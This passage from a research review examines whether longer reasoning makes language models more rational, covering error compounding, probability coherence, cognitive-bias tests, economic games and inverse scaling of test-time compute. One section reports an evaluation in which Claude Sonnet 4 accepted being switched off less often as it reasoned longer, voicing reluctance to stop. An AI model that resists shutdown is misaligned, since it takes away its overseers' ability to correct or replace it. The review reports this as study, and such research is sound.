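Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100. After a short chain of thought, it answers 40 and gets 20 of them wrong. If it answers 70 after a longer chain and still gets only 20 right, it gets 50 wrong. The theorem explains why the number of right answers stays at 20, but not why the model answers more questions. A learned habit of guessing might explain that. Zhao and colleagues found that several models answered more questions after longer thinking, though a few others declined more often. The theorem doesn't rule out extra thought helping a model notice that it doesn't know.

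The theorem doesn't cover deduction. The question "What is 17 times 24?" already determines its answer, so a model that knows the rules of arithmetic has all the information it needs and can use extra steps to work out the answer.

The theorem also allows for reasoning to improve recall. The theorem limits a model by what its parameters contain, and a model may be unable to produce a stored fact straight away. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared three models with reasoning switched on and off, mostly on factual questions that need no chain of inference. Reasoning raised accuracy, and it often raised the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts even more, nearly doubling it in some cases.

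Part of the gain came from computation alone. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26%, compared with 21% with reasoning off. On these questions, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler. The model also gained from recalling related facts. With reasoning off, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the name right.

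*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model has stored from facts it hasn't. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts but only 5–15% of the others. We should expect roughly this pattern if thinking mainly retrieves what a model has stored. Some of the small gain on the other facts may come from inference or lucky guesses.

The information argument therefore predicts that accuracy on obscure facts will rise at first, while the model recalls what it can, and then level off. It gives no reason to expect a similar plateau in mathematics, or in research where the model can search for evidence.

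### How small errors add up

If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get them all right with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. This calculation assumes that the task needs every step, that each step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. From similar assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s, where p is its accuracy on each step:

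number of steps = ln s ÷ ln p

With 99% accuracy, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after 69 steps.

If the model finds and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do any damage, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes all 100 steps correctly 90% of the time. But a model that checks carelessly may also change steps that were right. If it spoils 1% of them, that adds 0.99 percentage points to the error rate, bringing it to 1.09%, slightly worse than if the model had never checked.

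| Checking | Steps that leave an error | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps before the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| Repairs 9 errors in 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| Repairs 9 errors in 10, spoils 1 right step in 1,000 | 0.2% | 82% | 348 |
| Repairs 9 errors in 10, spoils 1 right step in 100 | 1.09% | 33% | 63 |

When 99 of every 100 steps are right, checking helps only if it very rarely flags a right step as wrong. Proof checkers are valuable because they meet this standard.

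The figure of 37% comes from comparing a long task with a short one. A developer deciding how long a model should think needs to compare long and short reasoning about the same task instead. Sinha and colleagues made this comparison with a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then listed some of the words and asked for the sum of their values. Without a chain of thought, even very large models couldn't reliably handle more than about six words at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy. On the assumptions above, that means about one uncaught error in 10,000 steps.

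Dividing a problem into more steps helps by making each step easier, but too many steps can lower accuracy. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem in one step. If it takes ten steps and gets each right 98% of the time, its chance is 82%. If it takes 100 smaller steps and gets each right 99.5% of the time, its chance falls to 61%. In this invented example, accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that experiments consistently find this pattern.

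There are several theories of where the peak lies. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that the best length falls as models become larger and more capable. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusion and attributed the decline to errors that build up at a rate set by the difficulty of each step. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the decline to the limited capacity of a model's attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier parts of the text.

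*Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) derives a maximum useful length for reasoning by assuming that each step magnifies earlier errors. Under that assumption, errors eventually overwhelm the reasoning unless something outside the model corrects them. If each step instead shrank earlier errors, the accumulated error would level off and might never reach the point of failure. So whether there is a limit depends on how well a model corrects itself, as it does in the simpler calculation with 100 steps.

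### How an early mistake gathers support

A language model's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it writes each step based on the text so far, including its own mistakes. Pretraining teaches it to produce likely continuations, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors may be another error. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers had models keep a running total over many turns and edited the record of the models' earlier answers. They marked a turn as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. When the record contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate on the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors. Larger models handled long records better, but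 errors in the records still made them less accurate.

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. With reasoning switched on, they were equally accurate on the hundredth turn whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this result and adds that models can keep a counter that goes up by 1 at each step in conditions where they fail to keep the running total. Accuracy therefore depends on the difficulty of each step as well as the number of steps.

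This is strong evidence against the idea that reasoning models become trapped by mistakes from earlier in a conversation, but weaker evidence about mistakes within a single chain of thought. In the experiment, the model no longer had its chains from earlier turns, and its new chains didn't refer to its earlier answers, so it may have worked out each turn afresh. By contrast, a mistake near the start of the current chain remains in the model's context until it answers.

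Gekhman and colleagues looked for this problem within individual chains. They sampled 100 chains for each question and had a model with web search check the facts in them. On one set of questions, 41% of the chains with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Because hard questions may cause both false facts and wrong answers, the researchers also compared chains for the same question. The gap remained but seems to have been smaller, and even this comparison can't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

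A rational agent wouldn't treat its own guesses as new evidence. In one reasoning chain that Zhao and colleagues examined, a model went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005" without consulting any source, and the date was wrong. Suppose a model is justifiably 40% sure of a date, then invents three supporting details and treats each as evidence that doubles the odds. The odds rise from 2:3 to 16:3, which raises its confidence to 84%.

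With a penalty of 3 points for errors, the model would now answer, because its confidence implies an expected gain of about 0.4 points. Since it is still only 40% likely to be right, its true expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. A penalty can't prevent bad guesses if reasoning inflates the model's confidence.

If self-conditioning is common within chains, longer thinking should make models more confident in some wrong answers, and starting over should correct more mistakes than continuing the same chain. Sinha and colleagues found something similar across turns in models without reasoning. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, but asking the models to verify their own answers didn't fully fix it.

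## Psychological and economic tests of rationality given to language models

Researchers have borrowed puzzles, gambles and games from psychology and economics to test whether a model's beliefs and choices are rational. Most early tests used models without reasoning training. Since 2025, several studies have compared models with and without such training, and their results conflict on whether reasoning helps.

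### Classic puzzles

In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve tasks that psychologists had designed to expose errors in human reasoning. They ran each task ten times on each model.

One test was the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the test-taker must say which cards need to be turned over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, since consonants can also have even numbers. Psychologists often attribute this mistake to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits a rule instead of evidence against it.

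The researchers recorded whether each answer was correct and whether the response was human-like. Answering E and 7 with a sound explanation counted as correct and human-like, while answering E and 4 counted as incorrect and human-like. A correct answer with faulty reasoning did not count as human-like, and neither did an incorrect answer that matched no known human bias.

GPT-4 did best, with 81% of its answers right and 69% both right and soundly reasoned. In all seven models, most errors were ones people don't typically make. GPT-3.5 showed human biases most often, in 22% of its responses, but it made other errors in 44%. Some of these other errors were mistakes in arithmetic or logic. In a version of the card task about postage, Google's Bard correctly explained that two letters needed turning over, but then gave only one of them as its answer.

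The models were also inconsistent, solving a task in one run and failing it in the next. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat this as another kind of irrationality, and as a way the models differ from people. But psychologists normally give a person each puzzle only once, so we don't know how consistent people would be. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that people who judge the same probability twice often give different answers.

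A more serious problem is that the models may have done well on the classic versions of the puzzles because they had memorized the answers. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a game show, in nine of ten runs with the classic wording and in none with a reworded version. The rewordings make three of the tasks easier for people, but they helped the models with only one, a question about an HIV test. All seven models are also from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

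### Probabilities that don't add up

Zhu and Griffiths avoided the problem of memorized answers by checking a model's probabilities against one another, which doesn't require a known right answer. They asked four models about 24 pairs of events. For example, the models estimated the chance that a random day in England would be rainy, that it would be cold but not rainy, and that it would be rainy or cold. The first two should add up to the third:

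P(rainy) + P(cold and not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0

The answers broke this rule and several similar ones in the same pattern as people's answers. The results were close to zero for rules with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, and too high for rules with more plus terms.

A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's underlying estimates are a coherent 30%, 20% and 50%, but it moves each stated answer a fifth of the way towards 50%. The model then states 34%, 26% and 50%, and the sum is 10 percentage points too high. Such a pull can be sensible for a single estimate based on little information, even though it makes the set of estimates incoherent. Zhu and Griffiths favour this explanation, but a rival theory based on random noise fits their data about as well. Larger models were more coherent, though none was perfectly so.

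Current models do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them with a harder rule, in which the model first has to infer something from records. In a typical item, several news sources report on a claim, and the records show how often each source was right before. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that one source is careful. It thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is careless. It should then give the claim a probability of

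0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The best models now come close to perfect coherence across separate conversations on this test, though Goldstein may be right that fully achieving it is impossible.

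Other models did worse, especially when the records described reliability in words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts. On these items, the average conflict in Claude Haiku 5.5's answers was as large as the gap between 50% and 69%. All seven models were nearly coherent on synthetic items that stated every number. In every model, the items with the largest conflicts tended to have the least accurate answers, so incoherence was a useful warning sign.

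More reasoning did not go with more coherent answers. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Because models differ in more than how much they reason, Potash also compared different wordings of the same question given to one model. Answers to the wordings that drew more reasoning were no more or less coherent. Every model had reasoning switched on, however, so the study did not test whether some reasoning is better than none.

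### When a model's own words change its judgement

People who agree to write an essay against their own views often move towards the essay's position. Psychologists attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's actions. The effect is stronger when people feel free to refuse. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025, later published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same effect.

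The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, one about a statistical topic. The researchers either told it which essay to write or told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, relying on its broad knowledge and not on the essay.

Writing the essay still changed the ratings. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports a 1.5-point gap in ratings of Putin's overall leadership in the free-choice condition. This is a clear failure to update properly, because writing an essay on request provides no new evidence about its subject.

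Whether the model has something like a self is much more doubtful. Praise earlier in a conversation makes further praise more likely. This explains most of the effect, because the gap between the two essays was about three quarters as large without free choice as with it. Lehr and colleagues argue that it can't explain the remaining quarter. They had another model rate the essays, and found that differences in quality didn't account for the effect of choice. But the two conditions also used different prompts. Someone who volunteers to praise a leader probably likes that leader more than someone who is ordered to, and a model could have learned this pattern from human writing without having any need to be consistent itself.

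In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) described another way a model's words can lead it to make mistakes. They gave three models a standard business-school problem. A shop buys units for 3 francs, sells them for 12 and throws away any that are left. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The shop should order another unit as long as the chance of selling it, multiplied by 12, is more than 3. That chance falls to one quarter at 225 units, so 225 is the best order. If units cost 9 francs, the chance of a sale must be above three quarters, and the best order is 75.

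| | Average order when units cost 3 (best: 225) | Average order when units cost 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 177 | 134 |

When units cost 9, GPT-4 ordered 100 too many, while people ordered 59 too many. When units cost 3, GPT-4 did slightly better than people and better than the other two models.

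The researchers' "paradox of intelligence" is based on a later version, in which demand ranged from 901 to 1,200 and the prompt included the formula for the best order. GPT-4 often calculated the right number and then adjusted it, giving risk management as the reason. Zhi Chen, one of the researchers, says in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* that the model would "talk itself out of" the right answer even when there was no financial risk.

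GPT-4 did fail to act on its own conclusions, but the error was small. When units cost 3, its average order was 1,112 instead of the optimal 1,125. A shop that always ordered 1,112 would give up about 3 francs of an expected profit of roughly 9,100. The shop is guaranteed an overall profit but still loses money on any units it can't sell, so the setting isn't quite free of risk. GPT-4 is not a reasoning model, so the experiment can't show that reasoning training causes overthinking. Chen says the team has since found biases in newer models, some of which also overthink, but gives no figures.

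### Preferences and gambles

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences are transitive. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. If the models chose at random, about a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the fruit trader's. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

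Larger models also valued gambles more consistently with expected utility theory. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose their own highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. These results support the view that more capable systems are more coherent, at least in their preferences. They do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because they compare smaller models with larger ones.

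The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between the two. Another result is evidence against rationality. Larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbolic curve better. People discount the future in a similar way, which leads them to reverse their plans. Someone might prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, but prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. After 12 months, they will want to switch to the $1,000.

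Coherent preferences needn't be good ones, either. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The best evidence that reasoning training makes choices more rational comes from Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between pairs of gambles, and compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the highest average payoff. For the leading reasoning models, the correlation with this agent was between 0.86 and 1. For the leading conversational models it was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14. (The low figure for people probably reflects the researchers' choice of gambles on which people tend to depart from the highest payoff.)

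A rational agent doesn't have to maximize its average payoff. It could choose a certain $60 over a 70% chance of $100 if the first $60 mattered much more to it than the next $40. But its choice shouldn't depend on the order of the options or on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. The reasoning models passed this test too, as they were almost unaffected by order and little affected by framing, while the conversational models were very sensitive to both.

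Comparing open models helped narrow down the cause. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models, while the ordinary version of the same size behaved like the conversational ones. Other pairs of open models showed a similar difference.

The researchers used only three basic pairs of gambles but varied the presentation widely. They wrote new gambles to make memorized answers less likely. Still, finding the highest average payoff takes a little multiplication and addition, which mathematical training should improve. When the models saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, all of them moved further from the ideal agent, though the reasoning models generally moved less.

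### Whether reasoning reduces classic biases

Many everyday judgements offer nothing to calculate. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 managerial decisions covering six biases, with five decisions for each. Every decision came in two versions that differed only in something that should be irrelevant. To test for anchoring, for instance, one version included a number that should have no bearing on the estimate. The models answered on a numbered scale, and Kraishan measured how far the irrelevant detail moved the average answer:

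bias score = (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) ÷ (number of points on the scale − 1)

A positive score means that the answer moved in the direction people's answers typically move; the sign is reversed where necessary to make this true. On an 11-point scale, a shift from 5 to 6.5 scores 0.15 if people's answers typically rise.

The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their answers shifted by an average of 0.03 more, ignoring the direction of the shifts, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 less to 0.07 more, so reasoning is unlikely to have a large average benefit, at least on these items. Anchoring affected every model, with an average score of 0.16. Framing also shifted every model's answers, but in the opposite direction to people's.

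This is hard to reconcile with the results on gambles, especially since both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Perhaps reasoning removes the effect of framing when a model can calculate the answer, but not when it has to make a judgement. Kraishan cites an earlier comparison by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models were less affected by framing but showed no similar improvement on other biases.

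The study is a weak test of long reasoning because the models did little thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens on average when Kraishan allowed it up to 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 at every setting above zero. Within these ranges, more thinking did not reliably reduce bias. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring slightly on all five items, but with so few items this could be chance.

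*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) provides similar evidence on how models judge sources. Four models gave sources with impossible statistics about as much weight as sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. In both modes, however, they gave little weight to sources with unsound methods.

This resembles Stanovich and West's finding that more intelligent people are almost as prone to anchoring as others when they see only one version of a problem. A model that gets each version in a separate conversation is in the same position, because nothing alerts it to the irrelevant detail.

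Tests designed for people can mislead when given to machines. Framing changed the answers of all seven models in Kraishan's study, but in the opposite direction to people's, so a test that looked only for the human framing effect would have missed it. Tests can also make rational answers look like bias. The largest average score in the study was for loss aversion, again in the opposite direction to people's, but Kraishan notes that an agent maximizing its average payoff would answer in much the same way, so the score may reflect correct calculation rather than a bias.

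### Whether it is irrational not to cooperate

Economists use the public goods game to study conflicts between personal and group interests. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) gave language models a version in which four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them all into a shared pool. The pool doubles and the players split it equally, whether or not they contributed.

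| Other players who contribute | Points for a player who contributes | Points for a player who keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player who contributes 100 points adds 200 to the pool but gets back only 50 of them, so keeping the points leaves the player 50 better off whatever the others do. But each player ends up with 200 if everyone contributes, and only 100 if everyone keeps their points.

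Li and Shirado ran the game 100 times with each of eight models.

| Model without reasoning | Times it contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Times it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same, with extended thinking | 93 |

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in reasoning. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o itself write out 15 steps of reasoning, it contributed in only 33% of games. So reasoning can reduce cooperation without further training, though it hardly did so in Claude.

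For a player who cares only about its own points in a single game, keeping them is the rational choice. A player who also cares about the others should weigh its loss of 50 against their gain of 50 each. If it values each point of theirs at w times one of its own, contributing is worthwhile when

3 × 50 × w > 50, or w > 1/3

A player that valued everyone equally would always contribute. The prompt didn't tell the models what to aim for, so the game mostly measures their goals, not their rationality. In one trial, GPT-4o's plan for its reasoning included a step to "ensure self-interest", a goal the prompt hadn't given it.

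We can still check whether a model's choices in different games are consistent. In another of Li and Shirado's games, a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none. The partner gains only what the giver loses, so a player with a fixed w should give only if w is at least 1. OpenAI's o1 gave away 42 points on average, yet it kept its points in 80% of public goods games, where a w of just over 1/3 is enough to justify contributing. No fixed w explains both results. A dislike of unequal outcomes could explain them, if o1 expected the other players in the public goods game to keep their points.

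Repeating the game gives even a selfish player a possible reason to contribute, because the others may contribute in return. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. If the o1 players' goal was to earn points, they did badly as a group. Each o1 player may still have chosen rationally, since it couldn't make the other three cooperate.

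*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a game with punishment. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. Players could also join a group whose members could reward one another or pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3.

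OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But its average payoff per round fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and then to 37.0. If nobody had contributed, punished or rewarded anyone, each player would have had 40. Contributions of 12.6 should have raised that to about 47.5, so punishment apparently destroyed more than 10 tokens per player per round. At high effort, the players would have earned more if they had all done nothing, and more still if they had contributed the same amount without punishing anyone. Whether their goal was selfish or cooperative, this looks more like a failure of instrumental rationality than o1's refusal to contribute does.

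## Experiments that make a model think for longer

In the game with punishment, groups of o3-mini players earned less as their reasoning effort rose. Every player was a copy of the same model, so differences in training can't explain the drop in earnings. Other researchers have also kept the model fixed and either switched thinking on and off or varied its length. These two comparisons can give different results, because a model may gain a lot from its first few hundred tokens of reasoning and nothing from the next few thousand.

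### Tasks on which deliberation also hurts people

In an early set of experiments, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, drew on psychology to choose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and tested whether the same is true of language models.

In one task, the researchers invented 100 sets of rules for stringing letters together. For each set, they gave a model 15 strings that followed the rules and asked whether a new string did too. People can pick up such patterns without being able to describe them, and in some studies they did worse when told to look for explicit rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly, but only 64.4% of the time when it wrote a chain of thought first. Guessing would score 50%. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no decline.

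The study also reports a larger gap: GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0% on a subset of the problems, 36 percentage points above OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (57.7%). The researchers couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they had to compare two different models, which makes GPT-4o's own fall of 23 points better evidence of reasoning's effect.

Reasoning also made models worse at two other tasks. All six models tested on recognizing faces did worse when they reasoned, perhaps because words are a poor way to record small differences between faces. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, reasoning increased the number of rounds they needed to learn all the labels by up to 331%.

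On the remaining three tasks, reasoning did not consistently make the models worse. For example, people get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true, but the models generally got better, probably because they had seen a lot of formal logic in training. Human weaknesses therefore suggested where to look for problems in the models of 2024, but the models shared only about half of them.

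### Tasks designed to make long thinking fail

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models become less accurate as they think for longer. They varied the length of thinking in two ways. First, they told the models how much to think, combining phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" with a budget such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings instead. The models didn't keep closely to the budgets, but larger budgets produced longer chains of thought. Second, they had each model answer every question five times without mentioning length, then compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

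Only the first method is a true experiment. The second compares attempts at the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't distort the comparison. But a mistake may itself make an attempt longer, so finding more errors in longer attempts wouldn't show that the extra length caused them.

Two of the five main tasks were trivial counting questions padded with distractions. A typical prompt in the first task contained a statement that you have an apple and an orange, one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer was always 2. In the second task, the distractions were snippets of Python code.

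The third task imitated famous puzzles. In one prompt, the researchers gave the probability that at least two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is 1, but models recognized the birthday paradox and tried to apply its mathematics. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because the distractions made the puzzle harder to recognize.

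In the fourth task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as stress, sleep and hours of study. In the fifth, they solved "zebra puzzles", which involve using a list of clues to work out, for instance, who lives where and who does which job.

The table shows how three models performed when the researchers asked them to think for longer. It leaves out the famous puzzles, on which Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 both got worse.

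| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant numbers | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | No real change | No real change |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Improved | No real change |
| Predicting grades, without examples | Got worse | Unclear | Got worse |
| Predicting grades, with 8 or 16 examples | No real change | No real change | No real change |
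| Zebra puzzles | Rose, fell, then recovered | Unclear | Fell, but within the margin of error |

The grades task shows most clearly what went wrong. Hours of study were the best predictor of a student's grade, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied on them when it answered at once, but as it thought for longer, it relied less on study and more on sleep and stress. This is a failure of epistemic rationality, since the model had learned nothing new about the students. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely fixed the problem.

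When the models chose how long to think, all three were less accurate on their longer attempts at the zebra puzzles. In the longest attempts, they kept testing new hypotheses and doubting earlier deductions. Gema and colleagues suggest that models that choose their own length are more prone to overthinking than models given a budget. An equally good explanation is that models think for longer when they are struggling, since requesting more thinking did not consistently lower accuracy on the same puzzles. This could also explain the study's most dramatic result, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% accuracy on counting questions with five distractions, which appeared only when the model chose its own length.

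Longer thinking did not reduce accuracy on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. One of them, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, so irrelevant detail alone isn't enough to cause a decline. Gema and colleagues had to design new tasks to find one, and they acknowledge that most of these tasks are artificial. The study therefore shows that longer thinking can make a good model worse, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

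The models in the study are from 2025. Newer ones quickly stopped overthinking simple sums, but some of the other problems have lasted longer. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but could hurt on trick questions about wording and on simple physics, where a model's first answer was sometimes right.

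*HalluWorld* (2026) gave models descriptions of situations in which the truth was known, and found that thinking reduced one kind of error but increased another. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 misstated what it had been shown 1.7% of the time, down from 3.7%, but its error rate on questions of cause and effect rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that thinking helps when a model can check a description by rereading it, but gives the model more chances to invent plausible events when it has to imagine what happens next.

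### Whether longer thinking changes a model's stated wishes

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about safety. One set, called Survival Instinct, tests whether a model objects to being switched off, for instance when its developers have built a better assistant.

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and 47% with the most reasoning. In short answers, it tended to deny any wish to continue, while in longer ones it described a reluctance to stop and often questioned whether that reluctance was real. With more reasoning, acceptance rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1.

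This was the clearest trend in the 15 sets, and most of the other sets showed little change. With so many tests and models, some trends will appear by chance, although a fall of 13 points is large. The questions also measure what a model writes about itself, which may differ from what it would do. Even so, a developer who tests a model only with short reasoning can't assume that its answers will be the same when it reasons for longer.

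### Questions about obscure facts

Zhao and colleagues tested their 14 models on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions, without letting them look anything up. One set, FRAMES, requires models to combine facts, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The researchers told most of the models to answer only if they were sure.

Longer thinking rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much at high effort as at low, but its number of right answers barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were an exception, gaining more than 6 percentage points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At the lowest budget, they often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning.

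When the models thought for longer, the share of all SimpleQA questions they got wrong rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for one of the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

Most of these changes happened because the models answered more or less often. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer 93% of the time and answered correctly the other 7%. This fits the information-theoretic argument that thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned.

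The chains of thought sometimes look like confirmation bias. The model that grew sure of the wrong date, 2005, was gpt-oss-20b. Asked about an honour, it wrote that it could check the recipient's CV and that it knew of a list of winners on the organization's website, but it had access to neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar on a question about the size of a bail bond. With a budget of 256 tokens, it planned a search it couldn't carry out and then declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it wrote that it seemed to be "getting confirmation" and gave a wrong figure.

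Zhao and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its chains at low effort, but only 17% of the way through at high effort. They see this as a sign that the model settles on an answer early and then defends it. However, the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so 17% of a typical one is about three times as many tokens as 46% of a typical low-effort chain. At high effort, the model did write far more after first mentioning the wrong answer, but the extra text failed to correct it.

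Switching thinking on reduced the number of wrong answers for most models in the table below, which was a different effect from making thinking longer.

| Model, on SimpleQA | Right, thinking off | Right, thinking on | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
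| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

("Off" for the two GPT-5 models means a minimal setting that produced no reasoning tokens, and "on" means low effort.)

Both effects appear in GPT-5's results. A little thinking doubled its right answers and cut its error rate from about 25% to 15%. Going from low to high effort then raised the error rate by 9 points. At high effort, GPT-5 therefore made about as many errors as it did without thinking, but still gave roughly twice as many right answers.

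*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* helps explain why a short burst of thinking helps so much. It found that leading models store 95–98% of the facts in a test drawn from Wikipedia, but can't recall 25–33% of them without thinking. A model may store the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Thinking helped most with reversed questions like this one and with rarely mentioned facts.

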